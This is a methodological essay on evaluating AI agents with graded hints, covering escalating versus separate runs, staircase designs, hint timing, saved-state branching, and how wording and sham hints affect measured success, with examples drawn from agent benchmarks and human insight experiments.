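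*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of past errors with a simple task. The model has a list of words, each with a number. On every turn it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then checked whether it did the addition on turn 100 correctly. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Larger models also showed this effect, but Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not.

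That result is only partly reassuring, because those models never looked back at their earlier answers, whereas an agent on a long task has to build on its own files and notes. In a test closer to the agent's situation, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before writing a new one. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 51.9 to 17.5 per cent. GPT-5's success rate barely changed on those problems (88.8 to 88.1 per cent), but fell from 91.1 to 84.8 per cent on problems from another competition.

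Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not solve the problem. On a number puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, their new attempts still resembled the wrong solution more than attempts from a clean start did. A new hint in an escalating run implies that the last approach failed, much as telling the models did, and the agent may stay close to that approach anyway. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers improved.

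### What a fresh start throws away

Separate runs avoid carry-over, but they discard work that an agent in real use would keep. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that six of the nine agents in which the model directs the work keep refining one attempt using test results. Someone who watches such an agent get stuck will usually type a suggestion and let it continue. An escalating run is therefore the more realistic test of how an agent will do with that kind of help.

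*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) notes that restarting a coding agent may lose useful edits, while letting it continue may preserve the reasoning that misled it. Its solution is to start a new attempt without the old conversation but offer the agent the old edits, marked as unverified.

*PAUSE* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison of the two procedures. It started from 223 failed attempts at software repair and gave the agent a plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which served as a strong hint. In one condition, the agent resumed the failed attempt with its history and remaining budget. In the other, it started again with the same plan and a full budget. Resuming rescued 79 tasks and restarting rescued 81, but restarting needed twice as many calls to the model.

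The result suggests that keeping the history need not distort a hint test much. But the agent resumed just before its first edit to the source code, so the history contained its investigation but none of its failed repairs. A history with hours of failed repairs could distort the test much more. Resuming from a saved point also lets an evaluator combine the two procedures, by saving the machine and the conversation at one point in an attempt and giving each rung to a separate copy. All the copies then have the same partial work, and none has seen another hint.

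### Separate runs on matched seeds

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) used separate runs on a long task. Ahmed and Khalil first had GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo over chat for five shifts. The goal was to build as many USB desk lamps as possible with 7,000 Egyptian pounds for parts, technicians and transport, and the workers built two. Ahmed and Khalil then used the record to make a simulation of the first two shifts, in which another copy of the model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city.

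A seed fixes details that the real workers never observed, such as the stock of shops they did not visit. The agent attempted each of five seeds twice, once without a hint and once with a page of notes "left by a previous project manager". The notes listed where to buy parts, who could wire them and which mistakes to avoid.

| Seed | Lamps without the hint | Lamps with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
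| 11 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 0 | 9 |
| 13 | 1 | 13 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 9.2 |

Ahmed and Khalil computed 95 per cent intervals with a bootstrap over seeds, which repeatedly draws five seeds at random from the five, allowing repeats, and averages their lamp counts. The middle 95 per cent of these averages ran from 0.0 to 2.6 lamps without the hint and from 7.4 to 11.2 with it. The lower limit is zero because three of the five seeds produced no lamps without the hint, and about 8 per cent of the draws come only from those three. The seeds are matched, so the same method also works on the differences within each seed, which average 8.2 lamps with an interval of 6.6 to 10.2. With as few as five seeds, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

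Matching removes only variation from the seed, and much of the variation may come from elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 made three attempts per seed in each condition. Without the hint, 88 per cent of the variance in its lamp counts was between attempts on the same seed. With the hint, it delivered 0, 12 and 12 lamps on seed 13. The hint's average benefit in the three rounds was 0.0, 4.6 and 2.6 lamps, so an evaluator who stopped after the first round might have concluded that the hint was useless.

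Sol's benefit from the page of notes is too large and consistent to be luck, but it does not measure how close Sol was to a single crux, because the notes combine several pieces of advice. Ahmed and Khalil also revised the notes in response to Sol's mistakes, which may be one reason they helped Sol more than Opus.

Giving stronger and stronger hints within one attempt would have suited this task badly. On seed 11 without the hint, Sol found the right parts and the right technician but didn't order the wired lights until 14:19 on the last day. At the 17:00 deadline, two finished lamps were two minutes from the client's door. A strong hint that afternoon would have come too late, however close the agent was to the right plan. When an agent can use up money or time it cannot get back, the evaluator needs separate attempts, which can be slow. Each attempt took Sol 4 to 10 hours. Opus took 1.0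 to 2.6 hours per attempt and cost $2.88 to $12.46, excluding the cost of the model that played the city.

### Choosing the next rung with a staircase

Many attempts in a full set of separate runs reveal little, because the agent almost always fails on the lowest rungs and almost always succeeds on the highest. Perception researchers had the same problem when measuring the faintest sound a person can hear. They solved it with the up-and-down staircase, which plays a fainter tone each time the listener hears one and a louder tone after each miss. The volume soon hovers around the level that the listener detects half the time.

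With a hint ladder, the evaluator moves to a weaker hint after a success and to a stronger one after a failure, and starts a new attempt each time. Ten attempts on the chessboard ladder might go like this:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Succeeded | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

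The agent succeeded in all three attempts at rung 3, in two of five at rung 2 and in neither of the two at rung 1. It therefore probably reaches a success rate of one half at rung 2 or between rungs 2 and 3. The evaluator ran ten attempts instead of 60, with none at rungs 0, 4 and 5. To target a higher success rate, the evaluator can require two successes in a row before moving to a weaker hint. The staircase then settles where two successes in a row have a probability of one half, which means a success rate of about 71 per cent on each attempt.

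An agent cannot forget a strong hint once it has read it, so within one attempt a staircase can only move to stronger hints, unless each step concerns a new problem. Hearing tests avoid this limit because a loud tone does little to affect how a listener hears a later, fainter one. PAIR-Bench uses new problems. After a successful repair, the next group of failures in the same program starts one hint level lower, and after a failed repair the level rises. But a model that succeeds at level 4 starts the next group at level 3, even if it could have repaired that group with a level 1 hint, so its score for that group partly depends on how hard the previous group was.

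A staircase also assumes that stronger hints never reduce success. Suppose the second hint misleads an agent, so that it succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts at rung 1, 10 per cent at rung 2 and 90 per cent at rung 3. A staircase that starts near the top will mostly alternate between rungs 2 and 3. The evaluator will seldom test rung 1 and may never notice that the agent usually succeeds there.

Mixing tasks in one staircase causes a different problem. An agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the other half, whatever the hint. If the staircase picks a task at random at each step, it will then wander up and down the ladder, and the average rung will look like a measurement even though the hints made no difference. Running a separate staircase for each task reveals the problem, because each staircase soon gets stuck at the top or bottom.

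A staircase saves attempts but not always time, because each attempt has to finish before the evaluator can choose the next rung. At Sol's pace in Memphis, ten attempts in a row would take between 40 and 100 hours. With enough machines, all 60 attempts of the full design could run at once and finish within 10 hours.

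## When in the attempt the hint arrives

Whether a hint helps can depend on when it arrives. A hint to look at the colours under a domino tests something different if the solver gets it before placing any dominoes than if 30 are already on the board. An evaluator therefore has to report when a hint was given as well as its text.

### The start, a stall and the end

A hint given at the start becomes part of the task. If the agent then succeeds, it has shown that it can plan with the information, but it may still be unable to abandon a wrong plan of its own. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, Ammalainen and Moroshkina (2022) review experiments on people and conclude that a true hint shown before a problem makes solvers less likely to form a mistaken picture of it. A starting hint is still the right way to test whether a user who already has the key idea could get the agent to do the rest.

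An agent that has stalled, meaning it has gone a stretch without measurable progress, has to give up something it has been trying. It knows more than it did at the start, such as which files matter and which commands fail. Giving a hint at this point also matches ordinary use most closely.

A hint near the end mostly tests how quickly the agent can do the remaining work. In the chessboard puzzle, the colour proof takes a minute, so a late hint is almost as useful as an early one. When too little time is left to finish, as on the last afternoon in the Memphis simulation, failure after a late hint is weak evidence of how close the agent was to the insight.

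*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) compares giving software agents a hint at the start of a run with giving them the same kind of hint in the middle. It reports better results with the early hint for both models tested. Its explanation is that a late hint cannot guide the first steps, so the agent may waste effort or commit to a poor strategy before the hint arrives. But the paper compares two ways of training a model on hinted runs, so it doesn't directly show which hint rescued more attempts.

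### Branching from saved states

An evaluator can also compare hint timings by branching a saved attempt at several points instead of one. The agent runs without a hint, and the evaluator saves its state at, say, steps 0, 100 and 200 of 300. From each saved state, some copies continue with the hint and others without it. The difference between their success rates is the effect of the hint at that moment. Because the copies share a beginning, luck before that moment cannot explain the difference.

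One attempt is not enough, because its history may be unusual and even 20 copies of it all share that history. The evaluator should therefore use several attempts and average the results within each one before comparing them. Suppose there are ten original attempts with three saved states each, and the evaluator runs five copies with the hint and five without it from every state. That makes 300 continuations with an average of 200 steps left, or up to 60,000 steps to test a single hint. Testing a whole ladder this way usually takes too much compute, so it makes sense to test one or two rungs near the level where the agent begins to succeed.

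*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this design at one critical moment. Its models act in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, on tasks such as putting a heated mug on a side table. A model standing at the table with a cold mug often puts it down without heating it. Liu and colleagues collected 116 such states from 66 tasks and had six models continue from them with three different prompts: the original, the original with advice to consider possible dependencies among the requirements, and the original with both that advice and an example explaining that a mug must be heated before it goes on the table. The history, the state of the household, the available actions and the remaining budget were the same under all three prompts.

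The advice alone changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. With both the advice and the example, three models improved by 11 to 17 points, and a model called JEV rose from 19.0 to 24.1 per cent. The strongest model fell from 89.7 to 85.3 per cent.

The saved states also helped show why the advice did so little. JEV assigns a probability to each available action. With the full goal, it gave only 14.6 per cent to actions that led towards heating, cleaning or cooling the object. When Liu and colleagues removed the placement from the goal and changed nothing else, the figure rose to 77.6 per cent. JEV could identify the necessary step, but gave it less probability when the goal also included the easier placement step. An evaluator who saw only that the vague hint failed might have concluded that JEV lacked knowledge of the necessary step.

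The advice stayed in the prompt at every later step, so this experiment tested a standing reminder. A single message might have had even less effect.

### Less time and harder cases

Simply giving the hint at different moments and comparing success rates can mislead in two ways.

A late hint leaves the agent fewer steps in which to use it. Suppose an agent needs 120 steps to finish once it has the key idea, and the limit is 300 steps. A hint at step 100 leaves enough steps, but a hint at step 200 leaves only 100, so the agent fails however well it understood. To remove this effect, the evaluator can give every copy the same number of steps after the save, such as 200. The late copies then have more steps in total, but so do the copies that continue from the same point without a hint. If the real task has a deadline, the evaluator may also want to keep the original limit, to measure how useful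 the hint would be in practice.

Late hints also go only to attempts that are still unsolved, and these tend to be on harder tasks. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, half on an easy task and half on a hard one. In the first 150 steps, without help, it solves the easy task in 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the hard one. Suppose also that a hint works equally well whenever it comes, and that with it the agent solves the easy task 90 per cent of the time and the hard one 20 per cent.

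| When the hint comes | Attempts that receive it | Successes after it | Success rate after it | Successes among all 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 easy, 50 hard | 45 + 10 = 55 | 55% | 55 |
| At step 150 | 10 easy, 50 hard | 9 + 10 = 19 | 32% | 40 + 19 = 59 |

The hint in this example works equally well early and at step 150. Counting only the attempts that receive it makes the hint look much less effective at step 150, while counting all 100 attempts makes the late hint look better than the early one, because the easy attempts get two chances.

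Saved states solve this problem too. The evaluator takes the 60 attempts that were unsolved at step 150, goes back to their starting states and gives the hint there. Nineteen of the 60 would then succeed, the same number as when the hint is given at step 150. But the evaluator chose these attempts because they had failed once, and some would succeed on a second try without any help. In the example, 8 of the 10 easy attempts would succeed this way within 150 steps. The evaluator therefore also needs to run copies without a hint from every saved state.

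### People at an impasse

Psychologists have studied timing with remote associates problems, in which people look for a word that goes with three others. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". In two experiments, researchers interrupted people before they reached an impasse, just as they reached one, or after they had been stuck for a while. In a separate task, everyone then decided whether strings of letters were words, and the strings included the solutions to half of the problems. When people returned to their unsolved problems, they solved the largest share of those interrupted just as they reached an impasse.

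This may be because people at this point have explored the problem but have not yet become attached to failed ideas. Selection might account for part of the pattern. Problems still unsolved after a long impasse are probably harder than average, which could explain why people did worse on them. But selection can't explain why people did better at the impasse than before it, because the problems they left early should have included more easy ones.

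It also matters whether people know they are getting a hint. In other experiments with remote associates problems, seeing the solution three seconds before returning to a problem helped, but seeing a closely related word helped only if the experimenters told people to use it as a hint.

These experiments also gave people a break, which can help by itself. *Examining Tasks that Facilitate the Experience of Incubation While Problem-Solving* (Both, Needham and Wood, 2004) found that the benefit of a break for university students depended on the kind of hint and when in the session it came. An AI agent doesn't rest when paused, and its failed ideas remain in its context word for word. We don't know whether agents are also most receptive when they have just become stuck. An evaluator could test this by branching at the beginning of a stall and again 100 steps later.

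### New information in the middle of reasoning

The most thorough test of timing in language models used changes to the problem, not hints. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) let a reasoning model finish its reasoning on a problem, cut that reasoning off after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length, inserted new information and let the model continue. They used every problem at every cut point, so the late interruptions did not fall on harder problems than the early ones.

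The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and further tests included larger models and two other model families. The problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition mathematics), and LiveCodeBench (programming).

Wu and colleagues made the updates by having GPT-5 alter each problem and write a correction that restored the original, then checked the results by hand. In one altered problem, a triangle has two sides of length 10 and a third side of prime length, and the model has to find the smallest possible perimeter, which is 22. Partway through, the model receives an update that changes the two sides to length 8, allows the third to be any whole number and asks for the largest perimeter, which is 31. In the programming problems, the updates corrected details such as the permitted range of a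 variable, and some also supplied test cases.

Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the update came late. The main error was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is correct and returns to the original problem, even though the instructions had warned it to expect updates. At the 30 per cent cut point, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the errors after updates. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed very little of it. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 88 per cent of a sample of 50.

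Wu and colleagues put a sentence before the update to announce it and a short confirmation after it, in the model's own voice, that the update really came from the user and that the reasoning had to take it into account. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, though Qwen3 in particular still struggled with programming. A paraphrase of the confirmation worked about as well. Sending the update as a new user message worked slightly less well than inserting it with the confirmation, but better than inserting it without one.

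Even with the confirmation, accuracy generally fell as the updates came later. GPT-OSS was an exception on programming problems, where its accuracy stayed the same at every cut point and its total reasoning never exceeded 110 per cent of the original length. When Wu and colleagues regrouped the AIME results by the absolute length of the reasoning before the interruption, later updates were still harder to recover from, although the decline was uneven.

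These updates changed the problem rather than offering insights into it, so applying the results to hints is an inference. A model that has almost finished reasoning about the wrong triangle has to redo most of its work, but a hint about colours doesn't invalidate anything the solver has noticed about dominoes. The penalty for late hints may therefore be much smaller than for late updates. Distrust seems more likely to carry over, because a hint can contradict the agent's current approach just as an update contradicts the problem it was given. A simple precaution is to tell the agent at every rung that the hint comes from the evaluator and is correct.

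Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with a request to answer quickly. On AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B stopped reasoning almost immediately in 27.2 per cent of cases when the request came at the 10 per cent mark, 30.5 per cent at the 30 per cent mark and 4.6 per cent at the 90 per cent mark. An evaluator who gives a hint with a warning that time is short is therefore testing the model's response to time pressure as well as its response to the hint.

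Genuine hints can cause similar trouble when they arrive partway through a model's reasoning. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a model that either stopped reasoning at once or began its next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But", dropped the hint and went back to its earlier reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers reworded the hints as the model's own thoughts, began each one by saying the reasoning was unfinished, and blocked the model from stopping or using such words for the next 200 tokens (words or parts of words). This is a reasonable way to produce training data, but in a test, blocking those responses would hide the agent's failure to use the hint.

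When inserted text disrupts a model's reasoning, its content may not be the cause. *ConciseHint* (2025) includes a case in which frequent reminders to be concise made a small model stop without giving a final answer. With most agents, an evaluator can avoid the problem by giving the hint between actions. Outsiders can't edit the reasoning of many commercial models anyway.

### Corrections at the point of error

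An evaluator can also wait for the agent's first mistake and correct it. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 334 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They gave the model one of its failed attempts and a reference solution, and asked it to find the first wrong step and rewrite only that step. They discarded corrections that contained the final answer. The model then continued from the corrected step without seeing the reference solution.

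| What the model was given | Success rate | Problems solved at least once, out of 334 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.098% | 40 |
| Its attempt up to the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Its attempt including the error | 0.071% | 29 |
| Its attempt up to the error, plus the correction | 1.56% | 80 |

The correction raised the success rate from 0.07 to 1.56 per cent, about 22 times as high. Removing the error without replacing it made almost no difference, so the model needed the information in the correction, not just another chance at the same step. Corrections that the model wrote without the reference solution raised the success rate to only 0.17 per cent. Corrections that a larger model wrote with the reference solution raised it to 2.87 per cent.

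The results table lists 32 attempts per problem, which cannot be right for the rows without a correction. Solving 29 of 334 problems at least once in 32 attempts each would mean a success rate of at least 0.27 per cent, which is higher than the published rate. The published rates fit 128 attempts per problem much better. The correction makes too large a difference for this discrepancy to matter. The first row also shows that the model solved 40 of the problems it had failed 128 times when it tried them again without help.

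Yang and colleagues then compared corrections with hints given at the start, each a passage from the opening third of the reference solution. On a different set of 176 problems, the success rate was 2.38 per cent with the hint alone, 3.05 per cent with the correction alone and 4.62 per cent with both. The number of problems solved at least once was 11, 18 and 25, respectively.

The combination probably works best because the two kinds of help serve different purposes. An opening hint can point the model in a useful direction, but more than 60 per cent of first errors came after the fiftieth step, when the opening of a solution may no longer be relevant.

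The comparison does not show that later help is better. On each of the 176 problems, all 16 attempts with a hint had already failed, which puts the hint at a disadvantage. The help also differed in content, because the correction addressed a particular mistake while the hint was the same whatever the model did. To isolate the effect of timing, an evaluator would have to give the same text at both moments.

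A first error may also have nothing to do with the key insight. If an agent makes an arithmetic slip and succeeds after a correction, it was close to finishing that attempt, but its success is weak evidence that it could have found the insight. Corrections, like feedback, vary between attempts, so giving a fixed hint at a saved state near the error is better for comparing agents.

### Rules for choosing the moment

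The simplest rule is to give the hint at a fixed step. This treats every attempt alike, but step 100 may be early for a slow agent and late for a fast one. Giving the hint after a set fraction of the attempt, as Wu and colleagues did, adjusts for speed. It requires a complete unaided attempt first, because the evaluator can't know where the halfway point is until the attempt has ended.

Another rule is to give the hint when the agent stalls. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 36 settings of text-based escape-room games. An agent that takes 50 consecutive actions without completing a key step or picking up a new tool gets a hint that names the next location and action. *VisEscape* (2025), a similar test with images, gives a hint after 30 steps without a new checkpoint, and the hint can include the code for a lock.

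The limit affects the score. An agent that usually finds the next step after 40 fruitless actions would rarely need a hint under a limit of 50 but would usually need one under a limit of 30. Qian and colleagues report the number of hints and the total number of actions, but these measures overlap, because ten hints imply roughly 500 fruitless actions. Since the hints nearly give the next step away, the number of hints measures how many steps an agent missed, not how close it came to finding them.

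Detecting a stall is harder when a task has no checkpoints. Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015), in *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, recorded 129 people working on Katona's matchstick puzzle. The researchers counted the different grid positions each person had tried. They classed it as an impasse when the count stopped rising because the person was repeating moves or doing nothing. Most people went back and forth between searching and being stuck, so they often stalled more than once.

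Some participants could press a button when they felt stuck, but they pressed it no more often during these impasses than at other times. If AI agents are no better at judging when they are stuck, an evaluator should rely on what the agent does, such as repeating commands or reopening the same files. This can fail too, because a solver who keeps inventing new domino layouts never repeats a move but gets no closer to the colour proof.

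Training software for people often limits how soon a learner can get another hint. Sifu, a platform on which programmers learn to fix security flaws, has six levels of hints, from links to background reading at the first level to an explanation of the flaw at the last. In *Cybersecurity Awareness Platform with Virtual Coach and Automated Challenge Assessment*, Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021) explain that after each hint, players can get another only once four minutes have passed and they have submitted three more attempts. This discourages players from requesting one hint after another until they get the answer. Gasiba and colleagues tested the platform on 15 people and asked for their opinions, but did not measure the effect of the waiting rules.

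In four minutes, an AI agent could take two actions or 200, depending on the speed of the model and its tools. Counting submissions is better, as long as the agent can't get the next hint by submitting three trivial changes. The evaluator can prevent this by requiring each submission to differ in substance, or by not telling the agent about the rule.

Finally, an evaluator can let a person or another model decide when to step in. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested models in this role in *AI Assistants Overassist*. A student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first solved each problem alone. A teacher model then read its reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message, after which the student continued from that point. Four models acted as teachers on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and brain teasers. They stepped in on 90 per cent of trials, after seeing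 an average of 18 per cent of the reasoning.

Twenty-five people did the same job on a selection of 30 brain teasers. They stepped in on 74 per cent of trials, on average 74 per cent of the way through. On the same brain teasers, the models stepped in on 94 per cent of trials, 24 per cent of the way through. The models also revealed the full solution more often, in 14.2 per cent of their messages, compared with 5.4 per cent for people.

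If a model chooses when to give hints, it will therefore probably give them near the start rather than when the agent stalls. Many of the hints would also be unnecessary. The student would have solved six of the 30 brain teasers alone, but the models still stepped in on these 72 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people.

The models intervened more selectively when they could see the student's complete reasoning and whether its answer was right. Across all three kinds of problem, they stepped in on 54 per cent of trials, on average 56 per cent of the way through, and on fewer than 3 per cent of the problems that the student had solved alone. Their interruptions also did less harm, turning a right answer into a wrong one 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.4 per cent when the models read the reasoning bit by bit. People changed their behaviour much less when given the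 same information.

Teo and colleagues thus point to a better way to use a judge. The evaluator can let the agent finish without help, saving its state along the way, and then show the judge the complete attempt and its outcome. The judge only picks when the hint should arrive, and the hint comes from the prepared ladder. The evaluator then runs copies of the agent from the saved state nearest that point, with and without the hint.

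## How the wording of a hint changes the result

Two hints can contain the same fact about the key insight and still help an agent by different amounts. A hint's wording may also reveal that the problem has a solution, that the agent is on the wrong path, or that one object among many matters, and it affects how much the agent trusts the hint. An evaluator who accidentally changes what a hint reveals or how much the agent trusts it can make the agent look closer to the insight, or further from it, than it is.

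### Side information

The second rung of the chessboard ladder is "Look at the colours of the two squares under a domino." Each row below gives two versions of that rung.

| What differs | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a covering exists | To cover the board, look at the colours of the two squares under a domino. | To show that no covering exists, look at the colours of the two squares under a domino. |
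| Whether the present approach is wrong | Look at the colours of the two squares under a domino. | Stop laying dominoes and look at the colours of the two squares under one. |
| Which objects matter | Look at the colours of the two squares under a domino. | Look at the colours of the two squares under a domino and of the two missing corners. |
| How far to trust the speaker | Another solver wondered whether the colours of the two squares under a domino matter. | The author of the puzzle confirms that the colours of the two squares under a domino matter. |

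In the first row, one wording leads the agent to look for a covering that doesn't exist, and the other gives away the answer. Even a phrase that seems harmless, such as "the solution starts with the colours", is risky because an agent may take "solution" to mean a covering.

The hint "Stop laying dominoes" may help more than a hint about the colours, because the agent spends its time laying dominoes. But it assumes that the agent has already started laying them, which isn't true in a separate run where the agent reads the hint before its first action.

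Even a brief mention of the missing corners gives away most of the remaining argument, because the agent then knows which squares to compare. Similarly, in software repair, an agent told that "a value is read before it is set" has to search the whole project, but adding "in session.py" to the hint narrows the search to one file.

An agent's trust in a hint matters most when the hint contradicts what the agent is doing. The confirming sentence that reduced self-doubt in Wu and colleagues' interruption tests contained nothing about the problem. Numbering hints can also have side effects, because an agent that sees the heading "Hint 2 of 5" in an escalating run can infer that more help is coming and might wait for it.

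People don't always know that they have received a hint. Maier set the cord swinging as he walked to the window, so that the person wouldn't realise he was suggesting anything. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a fact placed in a file that the agent will open anyway. The agent then has to see for itself that the fact matters, which makes this a harder test than a message containing the same fact.

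Telling a solver that a hint is relevant can account for much of the hint's effect. *Problem-Solving and Reasoning* (Brosowsky, 2017) describes an experiment in which people had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. They had memorised a story about an attack on a fortress whose solution had the same structure, and the experimenters told them to think of it while they worked. With this instruction, 75 per cent solved the problem. People often miss such a connection unless someone points it out. An evaluator who gives an agent a similar solved problem as a hint should therefore decide whether to say that it is relevant, and do the same for every agent.

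### Labels on the chessboard

In *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon tested the effect of presentation on the chessboard puzzle by giving people different versions of the damaged board. Vervaeke explains in *Thinking and Reasoning Lecture 4* that one version replaced the two colours with the words "bread" and "butter". Both missing corners had the same word, and people noticed the match.

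Brosowsky reports that the bread-and-butter group solved the puzzle twice as fast as the group with an ordinary checkerboard. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* reports that making the crucial features more noticeable raised the share of people who found the solution.

The words "bread" and "butter" divide the squares into the same two sets as the colours do, so the faster group had no extra information about the board. But a chessboard's colours are familiar and easy to dismiss as decoration. Bread and butter also suggest a pair, and a domino always covers one of each. When people thought aloud, their "aha" came as they realised that the pairs were important.

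Another possible reason for the difference is that people guessed the experimenter had put the labels there to help, since "butter" is an odd word to print on a chessboard. A board with the same words scattered at random would separate the two explanations. If people merely guessed that the words mattered, they would examine them on that board too, but find no pattern.

So the wording of an AI agent's task is part of the hint ladder. An evaluator might describe the board as a grid of coordinates, as a chessboard, or as squares marked "bread" and "butter", and the agent's success rate without hints could differ between these descriptions.

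The reader's knowledge also matters. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts solved the puzzle better than other people but had less of an "aha" experience. Pointing out the colours presumably gives an expert less new information than it gives a beginner.

A label can also misdirect attention. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people are given a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and must attach the candle to a wall so that it burns normally. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. *AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) summarises an experiment by Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg in which everyone saw the same picture of these objects, but the labels varied.

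| Labels in the picture | Solved the problem | Used the box in their first solution |
|---|---|---|
| Box, tacks, candle and matches | 100% | 95% |
| None | 85% | 65% |
| Tacks only, pointing to the box of tacks | 77.1% | 54.3% |

The labels named things that people could already see. Naming the box made people more likely to use it. Naming only the tacks seems to have made them less likely to, but this effect is much less certain. The percentages, 85 per cent without labels and 77 per cent with the tacks label, would fit groups of only 20 and 35 people, and with groups that small, the difference could easily be chance.

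Physical arrangement had a larger effect in Duncker's own version. Everyone solved the problem when the tacks lay beside the box, but only 42.9 per cent did when the tacks were inside it. An evaluator can accidentally create the same kind of difference, for example by listing the crucial file first in one version of a task and putting it inside a folder in another.

### Rephrasing and adding content

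A paraphrase changes a hint's wording but keeps its facts. Rewording Wu and colleagues' confirming sentence made little difference, but that sentence contained no facts about the problem.

Adding facts can have a very large effect. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama-3.1-70B agent that wrote Python code to call tools. The ToolQA tasks required it to answer questions by fetching data from databases and documents, and the OfficeBench tasks involved office work such as handling email, calendars and spreadsheets. With documentation for the relevant tools, the agent succeeded on 66.1 per cent of the ToolQA tasks and 17.2 per cent of the OfficeBench tasks. Adding explanations and examples for the particular kind of task raised these rates to 96.9 and 89.1 per cent.

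The second prompt changed more than the phrasing, because it contained methods that the first one lacked. Alakuijala and colleagues wrote this advice by watching the agent make mistakes and adding guidance until it did better, and they note that other models may need further adjustments. Like the notes in the Memphis simulation, hints developed this way may suit the agent whose mistakes they were written to correct and make any other agent look further from the crux.

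The household experiment by Liu and colleagues also varied the content of the hint. Their general reminder, which changed success rates only a little, didn't identify any dependency, but the added example about heating a mug did. That example gives practically the missing step to a model holding a cold mug, but is only an analogy for a model holding a dirty sponge.

A paraphrase can have no effect while an example has a large one, because only the example gives the agent new facts. Neither result shows what effect rewording the example would have.

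The example's effect also depended on the model. Three of the six models came from Qwen3.8-27B, and two of these were the base model itself, which Liu and colleagues queried in two ways. When it wrote out its choice with probabilities, the example raised its success rate from 46.6 to 58.6 per cent. When they read its choice from the probabilities it gave to the option labels, the rate rose from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. The third, Decider v1.2, is the same base model after its developer trained it further to make decisions. It was the strongest of the six and the only one that did worse with the example. The fall amounts to about five of the 116 starting states, so it may be chance. But Decider v1.2 had little left to gain, and a hint can distract an agent that doesn't need it.

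### Several paraphrases for each rung

If an evaluator writes only one version of each rung, the results describe that exact wording, and more attempts don't solve this. Suppose the success rates for good paraphrases of a rung typically differ from their average by 15 percentage points. An evaluator who uses one paraphrase will typically be off by 15 points even after a thousand attempts. With four independently chosen paraphrases, the typical error from wording falls to 7.5 points. It therefore makes sense to spread the attempts over several paraphrases and use the same set for every agent.

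It is hard to reword a hint without changing what it reveals. "Look at the two colours under a domino" reveals that the two squares differ in colour, which belongs to the third rung of the chessboard ladder, even though the wording seems equivalent to the second. "Look at the colours of the squares under every domino" suggests that a pattern holds for all of them. To catch these differences, the evaluator can ask someone who doesn't know the solution to list everything they learn from each version, and discard any version with a different list.

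Small samples can make equally effective paraphrases look different. If an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time with each of four paraphrases and makes five attempts with each, there is about a 30 per cent chance that at least one of them will produce no more than one success. Before dropping a paraphrase for a poor result, the evaluator should run more attempts with it.

### Sham and misleading hints

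A sham hint has the same form and length as a real one but no information about the crux, so it measures how much an agent gains from receiving any message at all. For the second rung, a sham could be "Look at the sizes of the two squares under a domino", which doesn't help because all the squares are the same size. If an agent succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts without a hint, 35 per cent with the sham and 50 per cent with the real hint, only half of the improvement comes from the information about colours.

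This sham still directs the agent to the two squares under a domino, which is part of the real hint, so it is a good test of the word "colours" but a poor measure of the effect of an interruption. To measure that effect, the evaluator needs a sham with no information about the problem, such as "Take care to check each step of your work before going on." The general reminder used by Liu and colleagues was close to this, and its small effect suggests that their models gained little from merely being given advice. An agent that is about to give up might gain more.

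The evaluator can also give hints that point to a wrong approach, to test whether the agent acts on hints at all. "Each of the two remaining corners can be covered in only two ways" is true, but it points toward trying layouts one by one. A true statement is better than a false one because the evaluator can present it as confidently as the other hints without lying to the agent. Misleading hints belong in separate runs, since in an escalating run they would distort all later results.

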